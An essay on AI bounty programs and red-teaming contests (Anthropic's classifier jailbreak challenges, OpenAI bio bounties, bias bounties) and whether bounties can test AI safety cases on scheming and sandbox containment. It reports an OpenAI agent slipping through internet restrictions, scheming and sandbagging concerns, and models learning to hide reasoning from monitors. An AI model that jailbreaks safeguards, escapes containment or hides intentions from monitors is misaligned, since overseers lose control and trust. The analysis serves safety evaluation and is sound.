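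### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

The best-documented AI bounties tested Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers". These are separate AI systems that monitor conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, and block dangerous content. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to a range of forbidden questions.

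In the first round, Anthropic offered invited hunters up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prototype of the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the round didn't test a practical product.

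Anthropic then improved the classifiers and held a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. They spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case.

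Anthropic paid four entrants $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time. It had promised only $30,000 and added the rest for the two entrants who had not won a prize. It announced the prizes two days after the contest began, and the first complete success came about three days later. The money may have attracted better hunters or made people try harder, but participants had also had more time to learn how the system worked.

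The count of 339 participants apparently leaves out anyone who failed the first question, since Anthropic's chart gives the same number for people who passed it. Four of the 339 succeeded, or 1.2%, and the share of everyone who tried was probably lower. Failure is also common in software bounty programs, since most people who send Google a first report never find a genuine flaw. But Anthropic could estimate how long people searched without success, which software vendors usually can't do.

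Those hours allow a rough comparison between rounds. Suppose hunters find one universal jailbreak in every 3,700 hours on average, as in the demonstration. The chance that 3,000 hours produce none is:

e^(−3,000 ÷ 3,700) ≈ 44%

The invited hunters' failure is therefore weak evidence that the prototype was stronger than the system the public attacked. The two rounds also used different questions, and the public had an automated grader that gave quick feedback on whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out.

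The grader made mistakes too. It refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Most of the people affected tried again, and Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had stopped one question short.

After further testing, Anthropic redesigned the system. The old classifiers evaluated a user's request and Claude's answer separately, while the new ones evaluate them together. According to Anthropic, this cut successful attacks by more than half in human tests. A first check that needs little computation now screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use.

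Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts, finding one high-risk flaw but no universal jailbreak. HackerOne supported the human testing, and British and American government institutes also attacked versions of the system (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). If the redesign had achieved nothing and testers had found universal jailbreaks at the rate of the 2025 demonstration, 1,700 hours would still have produced none 63% of the time, so the fall in successful attacks is better evidence of improvement.

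### Rewards without published results

Anthropic has raised its rewards since the first round. It offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks when it tested updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they get free access to the model for testing. Anthropic has not published how many people it admitted to the current program or how many succeeded.

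OpenAI began its biology bounties in July 2025 with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a ten-question challenge for ChatGPT agent. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten questions answered with one prompt and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the number of questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI made the program permanent, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

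Even with full results, the rounds would be hard to compare because the number of questions changed from ten to five. If a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has an 11% chance of working on all ten questions and a 33% chance of working on all five. More winners could therefore reflect an easier test rather than weaker safeguards.

OpenAI appears to have published no participant numbers, hours or winners for any of these rounds. In the GPT-5.5 round, the non-disclosure agreement covered all findings, so participants couldn't publish theirs either. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards held, few people tried, or somebody won. The higher reward doesn't show which happened, because OpenAI could have raised it to attract more hunters or because the task had become harder.

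It is also unknown how often hunters find the same jailbreak. On Bugcrowd in spring 2019, 64% of valid software reports were duplicates. A similar figure for jailbreaks would help show which ones an attacker could easily find, but the AI developers offer rewards for novel or first discoveries and don't give the number of duplicates in their announcements.

### Disputes over what counts as a jailbreak

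Four people got answers to every question in Anthropic's demonstration, but two of them did not meet its definition of a universal jailbreak. The distinction matters for measuring how far one technique generalises, but an attacker who needs several techniques still gets the answers. Judging a single answer also requires a threshold. A rubric in the accompanying research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), counts an answer as sufficient if it covers a minimum number of listed topics. If the minimum were higher, fewer attacks would count as successful, even with no change in the model.

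In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of his examples came from a different model and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic also said he had gotten past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers.

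Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of their report. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) called the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

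0DIN, which runs a bounty program for generative AI, tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Anthropic models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. A suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. The fall suggests that Anthropic has become better at blocking known attacks, but new attacks may succeed more often. 0DIN also sells AI security testing, which gives it a reason to stress the jailbreaks that remain.

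Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. 0DIN's 11 successes don't contradict this, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without working on a whole class of dangerous ones. A count of jailbreaks therefore means little unless the tester also reports what each one let people do.

Anthropic and several other companies have drafted a scale that grades the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. According to Anthropic, the grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other factors. One that found the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been graded severe, but it would get a 0 today because every scanner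 can detect that flaw.

Under the draft, the company can raise the calculated grade but can't lower it. That removes one way to play down a finding, but the company could still give it low marks on the four individual scores. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne program for reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, but its announcement gives no reward amounts.

### Bias bounties and public contests

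In the summer of 2021, Twitter ran the best-known bounty for biased behaviour. It published the code of an algorithm that chose which part of a photo to show in a preview, and invited anyone to demonstrate harms. The contest lasted about a week and offered $7,000 in prizes. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won $3,500 for showing that the algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entry showed that it favoured English text over Arabic.

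Twitter's own researchers had already found racial and gender differences in the cropping, and the company had begun to show whole photos instead. The contest therefore added to the evidence but had less effect on the product than it might have had a year earlier. Unlike most software flaws, the problems entrants found could not be fixed with a small patch, and entrants had to show a pattern across many images because one badly cropped photo proves little.

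Later contests admitted far more people. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models in an event supported by the White House. Their attacks succeeded in about 15% of roughly 17,500 conversations. That rate is far higher than in Anthropic's demonstration, but many of the tasks were much easier, such as getting a model to agree with false arithmetic.

In 2025, the company Gray Swan ran a public contest on AI agents with backing from the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants attempted 1.8 million prompt injections against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules. Participants could try the same idea many times, so these counts don't measure how many distinct weaknesses they found.

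A bounty at DEF CON in 2024 targeted the documentation of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to Sean McGregor and colleagues in *To Err is AI*, 495 people took part. They could earn money by showing that the documentation needed to say more about the model's purpose, abilities or dangers. A panel from the developer decided which reports warranted a change. A participant could therefore succeed by showing that the model's ordinary behaviour contradicted its documentation, without making it do anything forbidden.

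### Proposals for wider reporting

In a 2022 report for the Algorithmic Justice League, *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, Josh Kenway and colleagues considered how bounties could help uncover discrimination and other harms. They argued that programs would need to reach beyond security specialists to the people an algorithm affects. Someone who has lost a benefit because of an automated decision may notice a problem that a professional bounty hunter might not think to test for.

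Scope is harder to define for such harms than for security flaws. A broad program could attract thousands of complaints that might each be true but show no general fault, while a narrow one could exclude the most important harm. The developer also decides whether the program continues. Twitter dismissed most of the team behind its bias bounty in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, and the contest did not become a permanent program.

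Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper about flaws in general-purpose AI. They want a standard form for reports, disclosure programs that cover more than security and protect good-faith testers, and a shared system for sending a report to every developer it concerns, since one jailbreak may work on several companies' models.

Anthropic restricts disclosure more in its model safety bounty program than in its security program. In the security program, it supports hunters' right to publish flaws after coordinating with the company, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. In the model safety program, hunters may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A hunter who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model would apparently need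 Anthropic's consent to warn the competitor.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published jailbreak could help someone obtain instructions for a weapon, and developers can't always block it quickly. That risk doesn't apply to the number of participants, the hours they spent or how many succeeded, all of which Anthropic published for its 2025 demonstration.

Legal protection is harder to offer for jailbreaks than for ordinary flaws because an honest tester and a criminal may send the same requests. Anthropic has suggested investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, which would catch honest testers as well as criminals. Its security program promises not to sue bug hunters who act in good faith, but Anthropic alone decides who qualifies, and the program doesn't cover jailbreaks. The broader protection that Longpre and colleagues propose would cover more honest testers,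 but a developer would still need some way to tell them from attackers who claim to be doing research.

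## What carries over to paying critics of AI safety claims?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounties each test one safeguard. A developer that trains or releases a model usually makes a broader claim, that the whole system is safe enough. A safety claim is a developer's statement that an AI system is acceptably safe in some stated respect, together with its evidence. The full argument is set out in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases for AI, expects a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages.

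Whether a bounty program can pay for useful criticism of AI safety claims depends on which kind of claim the critic attacks. It can't pay for "a flaw" in hundreds of pages of argument the way it pays for a flaw in a website.

### A safety case from Google DeepMind

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Its main claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm in this way. The argument has two premises:

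1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what it is and what situation it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, so a critic has to dispute one of them. The second premise depends on tests that Google DeepMind has made public. A critic who got the model to pass both the stealth tests and the awareness tests, perhaps with better prompts, would have a result that others could reproduce. The first premise depends on expert opinion and on a judgement about how well companies supervise their staff.

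Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues challenged both premises in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). To challenge the first, they looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls.

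These are good counter-examples, but a bounty judge would struggle with them. The safety case doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so that example fails their test. The CrowdStrike example meets it, but that was an accident, and Google DeepMind could reply that its premise is about deliberate sabotage. The reviewers could answer that a saboteur can disguise an attack as a mistake. That seems right, but a judge would have to weigh the two arguments, because there is no attack to rerun.

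The reviewers' doubts about the second premise were also partly matters of judgement. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model is less stealthy than top humans on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that this holds in real use. They also saw no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation.

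The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines advise developers, among other things, to avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, and monitor agents live so that an alert can pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines don't cover deployment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases as an internal process and thought frontier training should have no live internet access.

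Each recommendation becomes a safety claim once a developer says it has followed it. The table gives hypothetical claims of this sort.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| A model in training can't reach the live internet | One message that gets out |
| Nobody can alter a stored transcript | One altered transcript |
| The monitor catches at least 99% of misaligned actions | Too many misses on an agreed sample |
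| Our tests cover the important risks | A missing risk, if the judges agree that it is important |
| The protections are sufficient together | No single result |

One demonstration is enough to refute either of the first two claims, but refuting the third takes statistics. Suppose the judges pick 100 misaligned actions at random before the test. If the monitor misses 1% of such actions on average, the chance that it misses five or more of the 100 is only about 0.3%, so five misses would be strong evidence against the claim. Five misses that a critic found by searching for weak spots would not be strong evidence, because the claim is about the average case.

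A developer can sometimes make a judgement claim easier to attack by rewording it. "Our tests cover the important risks" could become "every route to losses above $1 billion is on this list". A critic could then win by naming a route that isn't on the list. The judges would still have to decide whether the route is plausible, but they would agree on what they were looking for.

### Six conditions for a working bounty

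Software bounties work best under six conditions, which the table applies to both kinds of safety claim.

| Condition | Claim that one demonstration can refute | Claim that depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible demonstration | Usually possible if the developer freezes the model version | Rare, since critics offer arguments and examples |
| Agreed severity | Possible with a published scale | Missing if terms such as "severe harm" are undefined |
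| Recognisable duplicates | Two reports match if one repair stops both | Objections often overlap only in part |
| Legal access | Needs permission to attack, and vetting for weapons topics | Often needs confidential evidence too |
| Many capable hunters | Hundreds already enter jailbreak contests | Probably far fewer |
| Possible repair | Often, though it may block harmless requests too | May mean new tests, a narrower claim or a delayed release |

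Duplicate reports are harder to recognise for AI than for ordinary software. Two reports of the same software flaw usually point to the same lines of code, but two jailbreaks that use the same trick may have no words in common. The repair test in the table is workable, but the judges can't apply it until the developer has built a repair.

Access is the biggest obstacle for judgement claims. Barrett and colleagues had no description of the full system around the model and no analysis of its hazards. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An unpaid critic in that position could spend weeks on an objection that a confidential document already answers. The reviewers recommend that developers publish what they can, say what they have withheld and why it matters, and show the withheld material to trusted outsiders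 under controlled access.

The last condition matters less for safety claims than for software. A vendor gains little from another report of a flaw it can't repair, but someone deciding whether to release a model benefits from learning that a safety claim is false, even if nobody knows how to fix the problem. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) cites earlier work that makes a similar point, that bounties could pay for valuable information when no immediate fix exists.

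### Which findings transfer?

**Higher pay redirects effort more than it increases it.** This probably holds for testable claims, since many of the same people would be choosing among targets. A developer should therefore offer its highest rewards for the claims that matter most to its decision. The pattern is less likely to hold for judgement claims. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Ho and others on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which higher pay improved results when workers believed more effort would make a difference. A critic who thinks the verdict depends on the judge's taste has little reason to spend more time on an argument.

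**Somebody has to fund triage.** This matters even more for safety claims, because a judge can rerun many attacks in minutes but has to read an argument from start to finish, and AI tools make plausible arguments easy to produce. If a safety case drew 200 critiques and each took a specialist six hours to assess, the work would take 1,200 hours. The DeepMind review took roughly 620 hours, with six people working about one day a week for three months.

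**Entry rules exclude good critics too.** This is likely to be true for AI as well. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), some routes for reporting AI flaws are invite-only or leave important flaws out of scope. Vetting makes sense when participants will see instructions for a weapon, but much less when they will read a public argument. Some of the DeepMind reviewers had never worked on a safety case, so a rule requiring experience would have excluded them.

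**Overlap is informative.** This lesson carries over in part. Overlap between jailbreak reports means much the same as overlap between reports of software flaws. Overlap between objections to an argument can show which objections are obvious, but it can't be used to estimate how many remain, because the count depends on how the judge separates one objection from another. The DeepMind reviewers each read the safety case alone and noted their concerns before discussing it, which is the right way to collect such data.

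**A few people find many of the flaws.** Jailbreaking seems to follow this pattern, since very few participants succeeded in Anthropic's public demonstration. OpenAI is already acting on this pattern for security flaws. In November 2026 it introduced a five-tier loyalty program with larger bonuses at higher tiers, Help Net Security reported. Nobody has comparable figures for critics of safety cases.

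**Easy flaws dominate.** This is likely true of both kinds of claim, but easy objections can do more damage to a safety case than easy bugs do to most software. Barrett and colleagues write that closer contact would have let them quickly reject Google DeepMind's case on grounds they found very early, then ask for the missing information before doing more work. An undefined term in the main claim is among the easiest flaws to find, yet it can leave the rest of the argument without a clear conclusion. A developer should look for such problems before it pays anyone to search for subtle ones.

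**The target should not be the sole judge.** Of the seven findings, this one has the strongest case for carrying over to AI safety claims. A software vendor might save a few thousand dollars by grading a flaw too low, while an AI developer might avoid delaying a product by rejecting a serious objection. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review its risk decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These bodies can still be strict, and OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. But an outside critic would have more reason to trust a judge who didn't answer to the company.

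Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Such judges could sit on that body. It would be more independent than a company's own committee, though it would be judging its founders' claims.

### What does an unclaimed reward prove?

A developer may want to cite an unclaimed reward as evidence that its system is safe. Schechter (2002) gave the classic argument for doing so in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*. He proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it.

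If somebody sells a working attack for $5,000, the cost to break the system is at most $5,000. To establish a minimum, the vendor offers a fixed reward for each new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Schechter reasons that the cost to break must then be at least as high as the reward, because anyone able to find another flaw for less would have done so. His example was the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its encryption keys.

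Schechter suggested that a vendor start with a low reward and raise it over time, because starting high may mean overpaying for many easy flaws. A hunter who knows of an easy flaw can't safely wait for a higher reward, because someone else may report it first. Ozment later analysed this scheme as an auction in *Bug Auctions*.

The argument for a minimum assumes that hunters expect to collect the full reward. Suppose the reward is $50,000 but a hunter who finds a flaw has only a 25% chance of being first to report it. The reward is then worth $12,500 to that hunter, so a lack of reports suggests that the cost to break is at least $12,500, not $50,000. Hunters may also doubt that the developer will pay, or they may be able to make more money from the flaw elsewhere.

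Even a correct minimum may not be very reassuring. Schechter reasons that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. But someone who wants to build a weapon doesn't compare costs with profits this way, and a government can easily spend $50,000. The measure makes even less sense for a model that misbehaves without an attacker, because nobody has to pay for the harm to occur.

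It is more useful to ask how much silence should change our minds. Let *p* be the chance that a claim has a flaw before anyone searches, and *d* the chance that critics would find and report the flaw if it existed. After a search in which nobody reports anything, the chance of a flaw is:

*p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If *p* is 30% and *d* is 50%, this gives:

0.30 × 0.50 ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) = 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 18%

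In other words, out of 100 such claims, 30 are flawed and critics catch 15 of them. That leaves 85 claims with unclaimed rewards, and 15 of those are still flawed. The result depends heavily on how good the search was:

| Chance that critics would report an existing flaw | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

To bring the chance of a flaw down from 30% to 5%, the critics would need an 88% chance of reporting it.

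A second round in which critics report nothing would lower the chance of a flaw from 18% to about 10%, if it were as good as the first and fully independent of it. But some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the possible flaws are easy and half are hard, and that in any round critics have a 90% chance of reporting an easy flaw and a 10% chance of reporting a hard one. The chance of a flaw after the first round is still 18%, but the second round lowers it only to 15%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from hard flaws that the same search would probably miss again.

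A reward also attracts less searching when the claim is probably true. With a 30% chance of a flaw and a 50% chance of finding it, the chance that anyone wins is 15%. A $100,000 reward then has an expected value of $15,000 to all the hunters together, which would pay for only 200 hours at $75 an hour. Hunters sometimes work for much less, as they did in Anthropic's demonstration, but a developer can't always count on their curiosity.

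One way to estimate *d* is to plant known flaws in a test copy of the system and see how many the critics find. If they find five out of ten, the best estimate is 50%, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. The chance that the system has a real flaw when critics report none could therefore be from 7% to 26%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate of *d* too high.

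An unclaimed reward for refuting a judgement claim, such as "our tests cover the important risks", should hardly change anyone's mind. It is hard to see how anyone could plant a realistic set of errors for such a claim or estimate *d* in any other way. Critics may also have stayed silent because they couldn't see the evidence or didn't expect a fair verdict.

### A bounty for one testable claim

Containment is a good subject for a first bounty because a successful attack is easy to recognise and reveals no instructions for weapons. Containment has also failed before. As Zvi recounts, an OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot in September 2026. In this hypothetical design, every figure and rule is an assumption, and the last column of the table lists any existing program it draws on.

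| Part | Assumed rule | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No program in the training sandbox can send data to the public internet | OpenAI's view that frontier training should have no live access |
| Target | A replica with the same settings but no real model or customer data | None |
| Proof | A fresh random code from inside reaches the judges' outside server at least once in 20 reruns | None |
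| Length | 12 weeks | None |
| Reward | $25,000 per distinct gap, rising by $25,000 every three weeks to $100,000 | The maximum equals OpenAI's highest base bounty for a security flaw |
| Admission | Anyone who verifies their identity and pays a refundable $50 deposit, with a waiver for those who can't afford it | Deposits on cryptocurrency platforms |
| Duplicates | Reports match if one repair stops both, and hunters who file within 48 hours share the reward | Mozilla's 48-hour window |
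| Judges | Three outsiders whom the developer pays by the hour, whatever they decide | Audit contests |

A gap that opens only occasionally still counts under the proof rule, since one escape is enough to refute the claim. The random code makes a lucky guess practically impossible, so the judges don't have to trust either side's account. The developer can comment on a report but can't vote. It also has to say in advance what it will do if somebody wins, such as pausing every training run that uses the same sandbox until it has closed the gap.

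The budget makes further assumptions:

| Item | Assumed calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prize fund | Three rewards at $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Invited experts | 30 people × 40 hours × $75 | $90,000 |
| Triage | 560 hours × $100 | $56,000 |
| Judges | 3 people × 40 hours × $200 | $24,000 |
| Running the replica | Lump sum | $50,000 |
| Repairs | 3 gaps × 100 hours × $100 | $30,000 |
| Total | | $550,000 |

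The prize fund equals the $300,000 that the AI security company Gray Swan put up for its new jailbreak contest (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The triage figure assumes 400 reports. An automatic test rejects 320 of them, which take 15 minutes of staff time each, and the other 80 take six hours each. If staff instead spent three hours on every report, triage would cost $120,000. With four times as many reports, it would cost $224,000 even with the automatic test, so the organisers need the right to pause intake.

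If nobody finds a gap, the program still costs $220,000. The invited experts are included partly because, without them, the developer would then know only that nobody had claimed the money. The experts log their hours and search a copy that contains ten planted gaps, so the organisers can estimate *d*.

Participants should be free to use AI agents, because the claim is about what a model could do, and a model may find routes that people miss. OpenAI already uses its strongest models to attack its containment. But the program would test the replica rather than the real cluster, and the two could differ in some small setting that matters.

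This claim suits a bounty largely because it closely resembles an ordinary security claim. Even a perfect result would show nothing about whether the model would try to escape or what it would do after release.

### Open bounties or retained reviewers?

The best argument for an open bounty is that the developer doesn't choose its own critics. A clear demonstration also settles the matter regardless of who provides it, so an unknown student can refute a large company's safety claim.

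Unlike bounty hunters, retained reviewers can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the internal evidence, and the developer knows how many hours they spent. They can also report a doubt that falls short of a refutation, such as the DeepMind reviewers' opinion that the tests gave only weak support to the broader claims. A bounty would probably have paid nothing for that opinion, although it may be what a decision-maker most needs to hear.

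A reviewer can also conclude that the developer is right. OpenAI had accidentally let automated graders see some models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. This could teach a model to hide its intentions, but OpenAI argued that the mistake hadn't damaged its ability to monitor its models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. That is useful information from a knowledgeable outsider, and a bounty gives nobody a reason to produce it.

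But the same review shows why retained reviewers need oversight. Redwood Research discussed the evidence with OpenAI staff and invited other frontier AI companies to get in touch if they wanted similar reviews. These are sensible ways to learn the facts and find more work, but a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Barrett and colleagues tried to counter the developer's bias towards its own conclusion by setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. A developer could reduce bias further by letting an outside body choose the reviewers and by agreeing in advance to publish their findings.

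Paying reviewers is cheaper than running a bounty when the target is a whole argument. At $100 an hour, the roughly 620 hours spent on the DeepMind review would cost about $62,000, a ninth of the containment program's budget. However, the reviewers examined a complete safety case, while the bounty would test one claim much more rigorously.

In *Bug Bounties Are Not Security*, Schneier calls bounties a reasonable addition to a software security program but no substitute for hiring analysts and testers. The same division of labour suits safety cases. Reviewers can first settle the definitions and identify the claims that the conclusion most depends on. The developer can then offer bounties on the claims in that group that a demonstration could refute.

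In Google DeepMind's case, reviewers would be the right people to examine whether severe harm requires stealth. An open bounty could reward anyone who got Gemini 2.5 Pro to pass the published stealth tests, with a separate reward for the awareness tests. The second premise says that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, so a hunter who won only one reward would not have refuted it, but the argument would then depend entirely on the other set of tests.
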